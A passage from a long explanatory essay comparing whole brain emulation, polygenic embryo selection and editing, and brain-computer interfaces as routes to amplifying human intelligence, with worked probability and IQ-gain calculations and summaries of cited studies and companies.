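4. The resulting brain-like AI would not have any person's values, and its builders might not understand why it worked.
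5. So money spent on emulation could produce an AI more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI designed without copying the brain.

Bostrom added that emulations would only postpone the problem of AI. Somebody would presumably still build superintelligent AI afterwards, so the world would have to survive two transitions.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if conventional AI comes first and 40% if brain-like AI does. If emulations come first, suppose there is a 5% chance that they cause a catastrophe themselves. If they don't, suppose there is a 20% chance that the later AI causes one, which is lower than 30% because the emulations have helped to prepare for it. The total chance of catastrophe if emulations come first is then 5% + (95% × 20%) = 24%.

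Now suppose that conventional AI would certainly come first without an emulation programme. With the programme, brain research has a 10% chance of coming first, and if it does, there is an 80% chance that it produces brain-like AI.

| What comes first | Chance | Chance of catastrophe if so | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional AI | 90% | 30% | 27.0% |
| Brain-like AI | 8% | 40% | 3.2% |
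| Emulation | 2% | 24% | 0.5% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **30.7%** |

The programme raises the risk from 30% to 30.7%, even though emulation is the safest of the three outcomes. Let *q* be the chance that a winning programme produces a full emulation. The programme reduces risk only if

24*q* + 40(1 − *q*) < 30,

which means that *q* must be above 62.5%. If emulations made the later AI safer still, with a 10% risk instead of 20%, *q* would only have to be above about 39%. The chance that brain research wins the race affects how much the programme matters, but not whether it helps or harms.

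The 5% figure is especially open to dispute. Bostrom expected emulations to arrive more gradually than AI, giving society time to adjust. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* questions this because progress in emulation could be abrupt. A nearly correct emulation might be useless, while a correct one could do any office job, and its owner could copy it the same day.

The 40% figure matters more, because if brain-like AI is no worse than conventional AI, the argument fails and any chance of an emulation is a gain. Bostrom thought brain-like AI was worse because people could build it without understanding it. That set it apart from conventional AI more clearly in 2014 than it does now, since developers train today's language models without understanding them very well either. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention a hope that AI built like a brain would be easier to align with human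 values. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and lists brain-like AI alongside emulations as a way to avoid the alignment problem. That conclusion is hasty, because a system could use the brain's way of learning without having the drives that make most people care about others.

### Whether half an emulation is worth stealing

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the fullest recent argument that *q* is low. Its author thinks that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would mostly help AI developers. Some parts of the brain are far harder to measure and model than others, so researchers will be able to model the easy parts before the hard ones.

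The essay rejects three ways a project might try to avoid this. The project could fill the gaps with machine learning, but then the parts of the mind that nobody copied would work in some inhuman way, and the project would have shown AI companies how to combine brain parts with ordinary AI. It could leave out learning and copy only the fast electrical signals, but that would produce someone who could think for perhaps a minute and would be about as useful as a language model. It could also work in secret until it finished, but so large a project probably couldn't keep its secrets for that long.

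The historical evidence points the other way. The 2026 essay sorts the main advances in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. The original idea of a neural network and the image-recognition networks of 1989 drew on it heavily. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the standard training method did not draw on it at all. The essay concludes that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. According to the essay, the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendix containing this estimate, but the history is easy to check and broadly right.

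However, the average past contribution of neuroscience to AI is a poor guide to what a programme would contribute once it starts to succeed. Neuroscience may have contributed so little because it has not yet discovered how the brain learns. The two essays are therefore compatible. Emulation research is probably harmless while it makes little progress, and becomes more dangerous if it nears success. The danger would matter most if governments halted conventional AI, because brain research could then become the quickest remaining route to AGI.

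Hanson is less worried, even about emulation succeeding. He compares it to moving an old program to a new computer, which an engineer can do by writing software that imitates the old machine, without reading the program. He thinks the brain's design may be so tangled that copying it will be easier than extracting anything useful from it. This is also Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis. The roundworm is slight evidence against it, since researchers have had its wiring for forty years and still don't know the rules its neurons follow.

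People differ mostly in how their brains are wired, while the rules for learning are much the same in everyone. An AI developer would want the rules and would have little use for one person's wiring diagram, so funding brain mapping should be safer than funding research on how neurons learn. The essay against emulation allows a possible exception for mapping, citing the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes argues that wiring diagrams would help explain the older parts of the brain that give people their social instincts, knowledge that alignment researchers could use. But nobody can run a person from a map alone, so anyone who wants a full emulation will eventually need the dangerous knowledge of how neurons learn.

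Publishing emulation research raises the same conflict. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour open development of emulation if its users can keep their computers secure. If they can't, openness may make things worse, since anyone who broke into a computer could steal a copy of a person. Openness would also give AI developers every partial result, so a funder who accepts the coupling argument has a reason to prefer secrecy even if computers are secure.

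### Computing with living brain cells

A few laboratories use living neurons as computer parts instead of copying them. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, connected about 800,000 human and mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The cells received a regular signal when they hit the ball and random noise when they missed. Their rallies grew longer within five minutes, though they still played badly. In 2023 researchers led by Feng Guo at Indiana University used a brain organoid, a small ball of lab-grown brain tissue, to help tell eight speakers apart by their vowels. Training raised the system's accuracy from about 51% to 78%.

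Ordinary software does both tasks far better. Living tissue also has to be fed and eventually dies, and nobody can copy what it has learned into another dish. For now, it neither enhances people nor seriously rivals conventional AI.

### Using neuroscience to make AI safer

Neuroscience might help with alignment without copying anyone's brain. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues suggest, among other things, training AI systems on recordings of brain activity, working out what goals the brain's learning serves, and using neuroscientists' methods to inspect artificial networks. They hope that AI would then see the world more as people do and fail in less surprising ways.

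Some of these projects could also make AI more capable. If a system learns from brain recordings to generalise as people do, it becomes more useful as well as safer, and companies will want it because it is more useful. The inspection methods look like the safest investment because they mainly help people understand systems that already exist.

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports the same doubt among sixteen specialists who met for two hours to compare ways that brain technology might help alignment. They could not tell whether the technology would add more to safety or to AI's abilities. They also judged that the approaches that could help most were generally the least feasible and the slowest. Small groups made these rankings quickly, and the organisers ranked cost themselves because nobody volunteered for that group.

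Coupling also makes it harder to create much smarter people while keeping a check on their intentions. To edit a person's goals reliably, neuroscientists would have to know how the brain stores and revises goals. By then they would probably know enough to build brain-like AI, or be close to emulating people outright, and would have less need of enhanced humans. There may be only a short period in which brain science is good enough to make enhanced people safe but not good enough to replace them.

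Monitoring might take much less knowledge than editing. Speech implants already turn brain signals into words, although nobody knows how the brain composes a sentence. A lie detector might work the same way, by learning which signals go with lying. It would need many examples of people known to be lying, and an exceptionally clever person might learn to fool it.

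## How much genetic enhancement could raise intelligence

Genetic enhancement requires far less knowledge than copying a brain, because parents can choose an embryo by its polygenic score without anyone knowing what most of the variants do. But even with ten embryos to choose from, they can expect a gain of only about five to seven IQ points over their average embryo. Strong amplification, a gain of 30 to 50 points, would take techniques that nobody has yet made work in people.

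### How a polygenic score works

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. To find them, researchers study a large group of people who have taken a cognitive test and check, one variant at a time, whether carriers score higher than everyone else. They weight each variant by the size of the difference. To calculate a person's polygenic score, they multiply each variant's weight by the number of copies the person has (zero, one or two) and add up the results.

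Suppose there were only three variants, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. An embryo with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third would score 0.8. A sibling embryo with one, one and two copies respectively would score 0.3, so parents who wanted the higher score would choose the first embryo. A real score is calculated the same way, but with an enormous number of variants.

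Geneticists judge a score by *R*², the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. *R*² ranges from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. Parents at a clinic choose among embryos that are siblings, so the score helps them only to the extent that it predicts differences between siblings.

### The gain from choosing

If parents have *n* embryos and implant the one with the highest score, they can expect it to beat their average embryo by

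15 × √(*R*²/2) × *k*(*n*) IQ points.

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula halves *R*² because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among children of the same parents. The last term, *k*(*n*), is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve will be, which is about 1.54 for ten draws. A score with an *R*² of 0.5 would therefore give 15 × 0.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points, and a score with an *R*² of 0.1 would give about 5.2.

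| Embryos | *k*(*n*) | Gain if *R*² = 0.1 | Gain if *R*² = 0.2 | Gain if *R*² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. In the last column, going from two embryos to ten adds 7.3 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 5.5. With an *R*² of 0.2, a gain of 30 points would require about five billion embryos.

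The last column matches the table in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), which introduced many readers to the idea. They assumed that predicted IQs would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an *R*² of 0.5. They concluded that selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

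In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated a much lower average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. The estimates differ mainly because Karavani's group used the scores available in 2019, which predicted only a few percent of the variation in IQ, while Shulman and Bostrom considered what much better scores could do. Karavani's group also studied families with many grown-up children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

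Shulman and Bostrom's figure may be out of reach for any genetic score based on common variants. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis that uses data from 2016 and 2017, pools earlier estimates and finds that common variants explain a little over 33% of the variation in intelligence scores. With a perfect genetic score built from these variants, selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 9 IQ points. The analysis suggests that better intelligence tests would raise the share explained to more than 44%, and genetic scores that included rare variants could explain more.

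The formula describes an average, so individual families could easily be disappointed. If parents choose among ten embryos using a score with an *R*² of 0.2, and IQ varies among siblings about half as much as in the population, the chosen embryo would turn out smarter than one picked at random only about 70% of the time. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) warns that children may not meet their parents' expectations, because their environment and the rest of their genome also matter. The best embryo might also fail to implant. The second best of ten has a *k* of 1.00, so the parents would lose about a third of the expected gain.

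### How accurate the scores are now

A genetic score can seem to predict intelligence well for reasons that don't help in choosing an embryo. If wealthy families have certain variants more often and also send their children to better schools, the score will reflect the effect of the schools. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies made this mistake by tracking variants common in well-off groups. Comparing siblings avoids most of the problem, since they share a home.

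Emily Merchant, a critic of polygenic scores, says in a UC Davis article that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour.

The best recent figures for intelligence come from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. It left educational attainment out of its score because of this weakness, and tested the score on British volunteers who had taken a short reasoning test. The score correlated with the test results at about 0.41 among unrelated people (an *R*² of 16%) and at 0.355 among 4,642 pairs of siblings (an *R*² of about 13%). Using the sibling figure, the formula gives 5.8 points for the best of ten embryos.

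Herasight argues that the true figure is higher. The test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results, which makes the genetic score look less accurate than it is. After a standard correction for this, the correlation among siblings rises to 0.456 and the gain to 7.4 points. In a smaller test on 736 pairs of American children, the corrected correlation was 0.41, or a gain of about 6.7 points. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than the result of one short test, but it depends heavily on how unreliable the test is.

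Outsiders cannot check the *R*² because Herasight keeps the weights secret, and one of the three reviewers of the company's paper recommended rejecting it for that reason. The company replies that a second score, which it built from public data, also held up well among siblings. That result supports the general pattern but not the exact size of the gain. No previous score had explained more than about 10% of the variation, even among unrelated people.

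Results for disease are weak evidence about IQ, because a small change in risk can be enough to keep a child from falling ill. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes follow-up studies in which picking the lowest-risk embryo cut the relative risk of some diseases by nearly half, even though selecting for traits like height did little. Researchers including staff of Nucleus Genomics, another screening company, published sibling tests of their scores in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025). All nine scores were for disease, as the title indicates.

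The gain also depends on ancestry. Most people in the large genetic studies have European ancestors, and a variant that is a good marker for the real cause in one population can be a poor one in another. Herasight's score kept about 66% of its strength among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, though the second figure comes from only 136 children. If the same loss applied among siblings, a gain of 6 points would shrink to about 4. Larger studies of other populations should narrow this gap, since it comes from the data and not from differences in how genes work.

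All these gains are still predictions. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, describes this kind of screening as experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. A direct test would compare the IQs of children from selected and unselected embryos once they were old enough to be tested reliably.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Couples in fertility treatment often get fewer than ten usable embryos, so it would help to have more to choose from. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, that he considers in vitro gametogenesis a priority for this reason. With this technique, laboratories would turn a skin or blood cell into a stem cell and then grow it into eggs or sperm. A couple could have 100 embryos without extra surgery, and with an *R*² of 0.2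 their expected gain would rise from 7.3 points to 11.9.

In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan grew mouse eggs entirely in the laboratory, fertilised them and got healthy pups, although most of the embryos died. Doing this with human cells is much harder. *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease*, a review of laboratory models of the female reproductive system, reports that researchers have taken human cells into the early part of meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes. In some experiments they have also produced cells that look like eggs, but they have not produced human eggs that work. According to *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species*, nobody has grown sperm past the immature spermatid stage in a dish for any species except the mouse.

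Choosing among sperm would offer even more variety, since a man makes millions of them a day, but reading a sperm's DNA destroys it. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* discusses a way around this. One precursor cell produces four sperm, so a laboratory could read the DNA of three and work out the fourth's. The laboratory would first have to catch all four, which seems impractical for now.

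### Selecting over several generations

Stem-cell eggs and sperm would matter most if laboratories could use them repeatedly. The philosopher Robert Sparrow called this "in vitro eugenics" in a paper whose abstract appears in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*. Others call it iterated embryo selection. It would go as follows:

1. Make a batch of embryos from each of several couples and pick the highest-scoring embryo in each batch.
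2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and grow them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine eggs and sperm from different families to make a new batch.
4. Repeat, and implant an embryo only after the last round.

Selecting the best of ten embryos once can only find a lucky combination of two parents' variants. Repeated selection can combine favorable variants from many people, and each round starts from the previous round's gain. At 7.3 points a round, five rounds would give about 36 points, enough to count as strong. Shulman and Bostrom use a more optimistic score, and their table gives upper limits of 65 points for five rounds and 130 for ten.

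These totals are upper limits. As favourable variants become common in the laboratory population, less variation remains to select from. The score also becomes less accurate, since each round of mixing can separate a marker from the variant it indicated. The child would have no parents in the ordinary sense, because many genetic ancestors would each have contributed a little, and this could put many couples off.

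Hayashi's group demonstrated part of the cycle in mice by taking new stem cells from embryos that came from laboratory-grown eggs, though it did not select for any trait. In humans the process cannot begin until step 2 works, and *Iterated embryo selection* calls this the main technical obstacle. Each round would also lengthen the cells' time in culture, where they can pick up mutations and lose some of the chemical marks that control which genes are active. A child could inherit those faults along with the higher score.

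### Editing many sites

Editing could in principle produce the whole gain in one generation. If each correct edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 30 points would take 150 edits. If each edit had a 99% chance of working cleanly, the chance that all 150 would work is 22%. At 99.9% per edit, it rises to 86%. If researchers had found the DNA letter that affects intelligence at only half of their targets, and just a marker for it at the rest, they would need 300 edits.

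*Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, models how editing multiple genetic variants would affect the risk of common diseases such as diabetes and heart disease. Some of those diseases are easier targets for editing than intelligence because a few variants have fairly large effects on them. Hardly any common variants have effects that large on intelligence.

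The best experiments on embryos so far changed only two kinds of gene. Ordinary CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos repair such cuts badly. A newer tool, the base editor, nicks one strand and changes a single letter. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods at a gene that affects cholesterol and a pair of genes for foetal haemoglobin. After ordinary CRISPR editing, more than a third of attempts to copy the DNA around the target sites failed, which suggests that pieces were missing or badly broken. After base editing, none failed, and the chromosomes carrying the targets were intact in every cell examined.

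The editing was still unreliable. When the researchers injected the editor as a protein, 61% of the 77 cells they sequenced had the change in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one copy and 16% had it in neither. Seven of the nine embryos they checked for consistency were mosaics, whose cells do not all have the same edit. This makes embryos hard to screen, because a clinic can only test a few cells and the rest may be different. The editor also sometimes changed the wrong part of the genome, depending on the guide molecule that directed it. All 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA died within the first few cell divisions, and the team could not explain why.

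*New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, CNN, 2026) reports that a Cambridge group that edited a different gene also found mosaics and stray edits. The Columbia study was published in Nature that September, and its first author said that many safety questions remain before any clinical use (IOCB Prague, *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair*, 2026).

Animals have had far more edits. The American company eGenesis has produced pigs with 69 edits so that surgeons can transplant their kidneys into people. But 59 of those edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, so one guide RNA could target them all. The company also edited cells in a dish, selected the correctly edited ones, and cloned them, which nobody could responsibly do with humans.

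Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells would allow something similar without cloning. Laboratories could edit stem cells, read their whole genomes and grow eggs only from the cells that were edited successfully. The embryos would not be mosaics, and the edits would not all have to work on the first attempt. So besides making repeated selection possible, the technique would remove one of the main obstacles to large-scale editing.

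### The companies

Three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, drew attention in 2025 for wanting to edit embryos. Bootstrap Bio has since closed because it ran out of money, and Manhattan Genomics because of a dispute between its founders, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting. Neither had published a scientific breakthrough. Preventive has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, and Nucleus is funding academic research on heritable editing, which it hopes to sell eventually.

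Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in 2026. Its scientists test whether various gene editors can correct mutations in stem cells taken from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases. When Tie showed a reporter cells that had taken up an editor, she called it "the very first step", according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026).

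Tie says that Origin is interested only in healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, doubts that the companies are being honest and thinks their real business is improving babies. There is some reason for suspicion about the wider field. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a 2025 meeting near Berkeley where about 100 scientists, investors and parents discussed engineering smarter people as well as preventing disease. The Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen co-founded, organised the meeting. But for now the companies' intentions matter less than their results, and the most informative published experiments on embryo editing have come from universities.

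The Chinese scientist He Jiankui arranged the only confirmed births from edited embryos. In 2018 he announced that he had tried to make twin girls resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. His work provides no evidence about intelligence, and he used the older kind of CRISPR that damages embryos.

### Large changes in people who don't exist yet

Even perfect editing might not deliver the predicted gain, because one variant can affect several traits. Earlier research found that some of the variants linked to intelligence are also linked to autism and anorexia. Herasight looked for such side effects in several thousand American children, and the results were mostly favorable. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no more signs of autism. Among the British siblings, higher scores were associated with slightly better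 health but no detectable difference in general happiness.

That is reassuring for parents choosing among ten embryos, but much less so for a gain of 30 points, because the children in these studies had ordinary genomes. With an *R*² of 0.2, a person whose score alone predicted an extra 30 points would be about four and a half standard deviations above average on the score, as roughly one person in 260,000 is. For 50 points, the figure is about one in 20 trillion. People with an IQ of 150 owe it to a mixture of these variants, others that the score misses, upbringing and luck. Nobody knows whether the effects would still add up in someone with nearly all the favourable variants.

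Plant and animal breeding is the best reason to think that many small genetic effects might keep adding up to raise intelligence well beyond its natural range. Breeders in Illinois have selected maize for oil since 1896, raising its oil content from about 5% to over 20%, far outside the range of the original plants. Modern meat chickens weigh about four times as much as chickens of the same age did in the 1950s. But they also have weak legs and overworked hearts, problems that breeders discovered by raising a great many birds. Doing the same with children would be monstrous, so anyone aiming for very large gains would probably have to proceed in small steps, testing each generation as adults before going further.

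### Editing adults

None of this would make anyone now alive more intelligent. Doctors have used base editing to treat patients, including a teenager with leukaemia, who received edited immune cells, and a baby whose liver lacked an enzyme. But blood and the liver are the easiest tissues to reach, because doctors can edit blood cells outside the body and the liver readily absorbs the fatty particles that carry an editor. The blood-brain barrier keeps most of these particles out of the brain.

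Raising an adult's intelligence by gene editing would require making dozens or hundreds of changes in each of billions of neurons. Neurons rarely divide, so a doctor couldn't edit a few and let them multiply. Benson-Tilsen points out that many of the relevant genes are also no longer active in adults. Nobody has shown that editing an adult's brain cells can raise intelligence, and experiments in mice probably couldn't settle the question, because researchers have no good way to tell what an increase in a mouse's intelligence implies for humans.

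## What brain-computer interfaces can do

Unlike embryo selection or editing, a brain-computer interface can help someone who is already an adult. The best implants now let people who can no longer speak produce words at nearly half the speed of ordinary conversation. But nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person think or communicate faster, and studies of how quickly people make choices suggest that a faster link to a computer would help little with most kinds of work.

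### Reading from the brain and writing to it

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second, and an electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect the change. To let a paralysed patient move a cursor, researchers record which electrodes detect more firing as the patient tries to move a hand in various directions. Software learns the pattern for each direction and moves the cursor that way when the pattern recurs. After a few minutes, users stop thinking about the hand and send the cursor where they want, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's own announcements.

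These implants mostly sit in the parts of the brain that control muscles, so they pick up attempts to move a hand or tongue rather than opinions or plans. With speech implants, the voice comes from a computer, as NDTV's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Brain Implant Helps Speech-Impaired Man Speak First Words* explains, and patients don't regain the use of their mouths.

Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it. An electrode can pass a small current that makes nearby neurons fire, but they all fire together, even if they have different functions. This is good enough for hearing. More than a million people have cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve of the inner ear through one or two dozen electrodes, and most users can follow speech. It also works for touch. In 2021 a paralysed man in Pittsburgh moved objects with a robotic arm about twice as fast when electrodes in his brain let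 him feel what the arm was holding.

Implants have been less successful at restoring vision. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) called retinal implants "altogether unsuccessful" because, after decades of work, every patient was still legally blind. That now looks too harsh, because in a 2025 trial of PRIMA, a newer retinal implant, 26 of the 32 patients tested after a year could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before.

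### Signal quality and surgery

The closer a sensor is to the neurons, the more detail it picks up, and the more dangerous it usually is to install.

| Position of the sensor | What it detects | What it takes to install | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| In brain tissue | Single neurons and small groups | A hole in the skull and fine needles or threads in the brain | Bleeding, infection, and signals that can fade |
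| On the brain's surface | Combined activity of thousands of neurons | An opening in the skull | Less detail |
| In a blood vessel | Combined activity, through the vessel wall | A tube passed up a vein in the neck | Few places to put it, and a risk of clots |
| Ultrasound probe | Changes in blood flow | Usually an opening in the skull, because bone distorts the sound | Blood flow lags behind the neurons by a second or more |
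| On the scalp | Blurred activity of millions of neurons | A cap | The skull smears the signal, and muscles add noise |

Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses a robot to insert threads carrying about a thousand electrodes into the brain. Precision Neuroscience instead lays a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface. Synchron's device, the Stentrode, is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes that doctors push through the blood vessels. РБК-Україна's *Прорив від Neuralink*, a Ukrainian news report, calls the Stentrode safer but says it mostly limits users to clicks and simple choices.

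In the first published study of Synchron's brain implant, two paralysed men in Australia aimed a cursor with an eye tracker and clicked with the implant. They typed about 14 and 20 characters a minute, or three to four words. A later American trial followed six patients for a year, and none died or suffered lasting disability because of the device. In 2025 Synchron showed a patient using it to operate an iPad. The implant could transform the life of someone who cannot move, but a healthy person can already tap a screen much faster.

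Electrodes implanted in tissue can stop working. Many of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled out of his brain, and Musk said that only 10–15% of the electrodes still worked. In the second patient, 39% worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says it has since made changes that improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that the device has caused no serious harm to anyone.

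Scalp recording needs no surgery, but it is still much less accurate than implants. In 2025 researchers at Meta recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers as they typed memorised sentences almost perfectly. Software decoding the signals from scalp electrodes got about 67% of the characters wrong. With a room-sized scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields, the error rate fell to 32%.

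### Moving a cursor

Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among 1,024 options carries 10 bits. In the standard test, the user clicks on whichever square of a grid lights up. If the grid has *N* squares, the score is

log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds.

On a grid of 1,025 squares, each correct click is worth 10 bits. Someone who made 58 correct clicks and 4 wrong ones in a minute would score (58 − 4) × 10 / 60, or 9 bits per second.

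In 2017 a Stanford group reported that three paralysed people using brain-computer interfaces reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. Neuralink's figures from January 2026, when it had 21 participants, are much higher. According to Tesla Mag, the company says that healthy people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second and that several participants have reached that range. One of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that he has also used his implant to feed himself with a robotic arm.

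Nick's score comes closest in these trials to better-than-normal performance, but it is his best result measured against other people's average. It is also far below what Musk predicted in 2024, when he expected Neuralink to beat the record by "orders of magnitude" and mentioned a figure of 100.

Another company, Paradromics, claims far more in its *Clinical Study*, which reports more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 with a delay of 11 milliseconds. The company measured this in sheep by playing tones and testing how well the electrode recordings revealed which tone the animal was hearing. The result suggests that the hardware can carry a lot of information, but because the sheep weren't choosing anything, it doesn't show how quickly a person could produce that information. In late 2025, American regulators gave Paradromics permission to begin a speech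 trial, starting with two people.

### Turning attempted speech into words

Speech implants have improved faster than most others. These are the main results, along with two for typing by imagined finger movements:

| Group and year | Participants | Words per minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, speech, 2023 | 1 | 62 | 24% |
| UC San Francisco, speech, 2023 | 1 | 78 | about 25% |
| UC Davis, speech, 2024 | 1 | about 32 | 2.5% |
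| BrainGate, typing, 2026 | 2 | 22 for the faster | 1.6% |
| Neuralink, typing, January 2026 | several | up to 40 | no figure given |
| Neuralink, speech, October 2026 | 1 | 75 | 5.8% |

Stanford University's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes a woman with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the whole body. The San Francisco group, which placed its electrodes on the surface of the brain, was slightly faster, but its software chose among only about a thousand words, compared with 125,000 for Stanford's.

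BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals, instead had participants try to move their fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) says they needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate the device. They used it where they lived.

Neuralink announced on 28 October that one participant in its VOICE trial had reached 75 words a minute within a week, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports. Neuralink called this conversational speed and is aiming for 140 words a minute. The current speed is nearly half the 160 words a minute that Zheng and Meister give as the recommended pace for a talk. At that error rate, the participant would produce a wrong word about every 14 seconds.

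If the figures hold up, Neuralink has roughly matched the fastest academic result with far fewer mistakes, but they come from a company announcement about one person. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) points out that other teams publish in peer-reviewed journals, while this prototype has neither scientific nor regulatory validation. VOICE is an early feasibility study, a small trial to find out whether a device works at all. It began in October 2025 and should end in October 2028, and FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists October 2029 as the deadline for reporting results.

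Everyday use may matter to patients as much as speed. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has ALS, now uses an implant at home to speak and to control a full computer, without researchers there to run it.

### Whether any of this enhances healthy people

All the participants in these implant trials had lost some ability, and the devices restored part of it. The participants' gains are large because they started from so little. According to an investor's report by Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore implants for enhancement once it has shown that they are safe.

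A healthy volunteer would also face the same surgery for much less benefit. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, a man with ALS who joined a speech trial in 2023 writes that people with the disease have "a different calculation of risk". He was losing his voice and could no longer sing to his daughter.

At least one healthy person has had electrodes implanted in his brain. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy paid a surgeon in Belize to do it because he wanted recordings of normal speech for his research. He was temporarily unable to talk after the surgery, and doctors later removed much of the hardware because the wound would not close.

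Memory research comes closer to enhancement, because it aims to improve a mental ability rather than replace a lost movement. Most of the volunteers have been epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. In 2018 Robert Hampson's group at Wake Forest recorded the firing patterns when patients remembered a picture correctly, then stimulated the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, with similar patterns. Short-term recall improved by about 37%. The same year Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated the side of the brain in 25 patients, but only when software predicted that they were about to forget a word. The patients remembered about 15% more words.

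A 2016 study of 49 patients found that stimulating the hippocampus and the area next to it made memory worse. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the improvements in 2018 may have come from partly correcting that damage. If so, the same treatment might do nothing for someone whose memory works well.

There is some evidence that passing weak currents through the scalp improves memory in healthy people. In a Boston University study of 150 people, older adults who received 20 minutes of stimulation on each of four days still remembered more words from a list a month later. But other experiments with scalp stimulation have had mixed results, and remembering more words in a laboratory is very different from being better at research. No memory study has come close to strong amplification.

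### Merge Labs

Merge Labs is trying to avoid the tradeoff between signal quality and surgery. It raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* names its scientific founders as Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. Shapiro's laboratory at Caltech is known for proteins that make living cells visible on ultrasound. Aflalo and Norman came from Forest Neurotech, which develops ultrasound devices for the brain.

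Merge says it will connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and send and receive information by ultrasound, with no implants in brain tissue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The molecules presumably have to make the activity of neurons detectable by ultrasound, perhaps faster and more precisely than changes in blood flow do. If they are proteins that the neurons must make themselves, Merge will have to deliver genes to a great many brain cells, and the blood-brain barrier will obstruct this as it obstructs gene editing in adults.

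Merge clearly has healthy customers in mind. Chowdhry (2026) says in *Merge Labs* that the company wants its interfaces to be accessible for broad use, and OpenAI expects them to give "anyone" a natural way to interact with AI. But Merge has no product, and OpenAI called the mission long-term. Altman hopes such a link would keep people from losing out to AI, but whether it would do so is a separate question from whether it can be built.

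### Whether slow output holds people back

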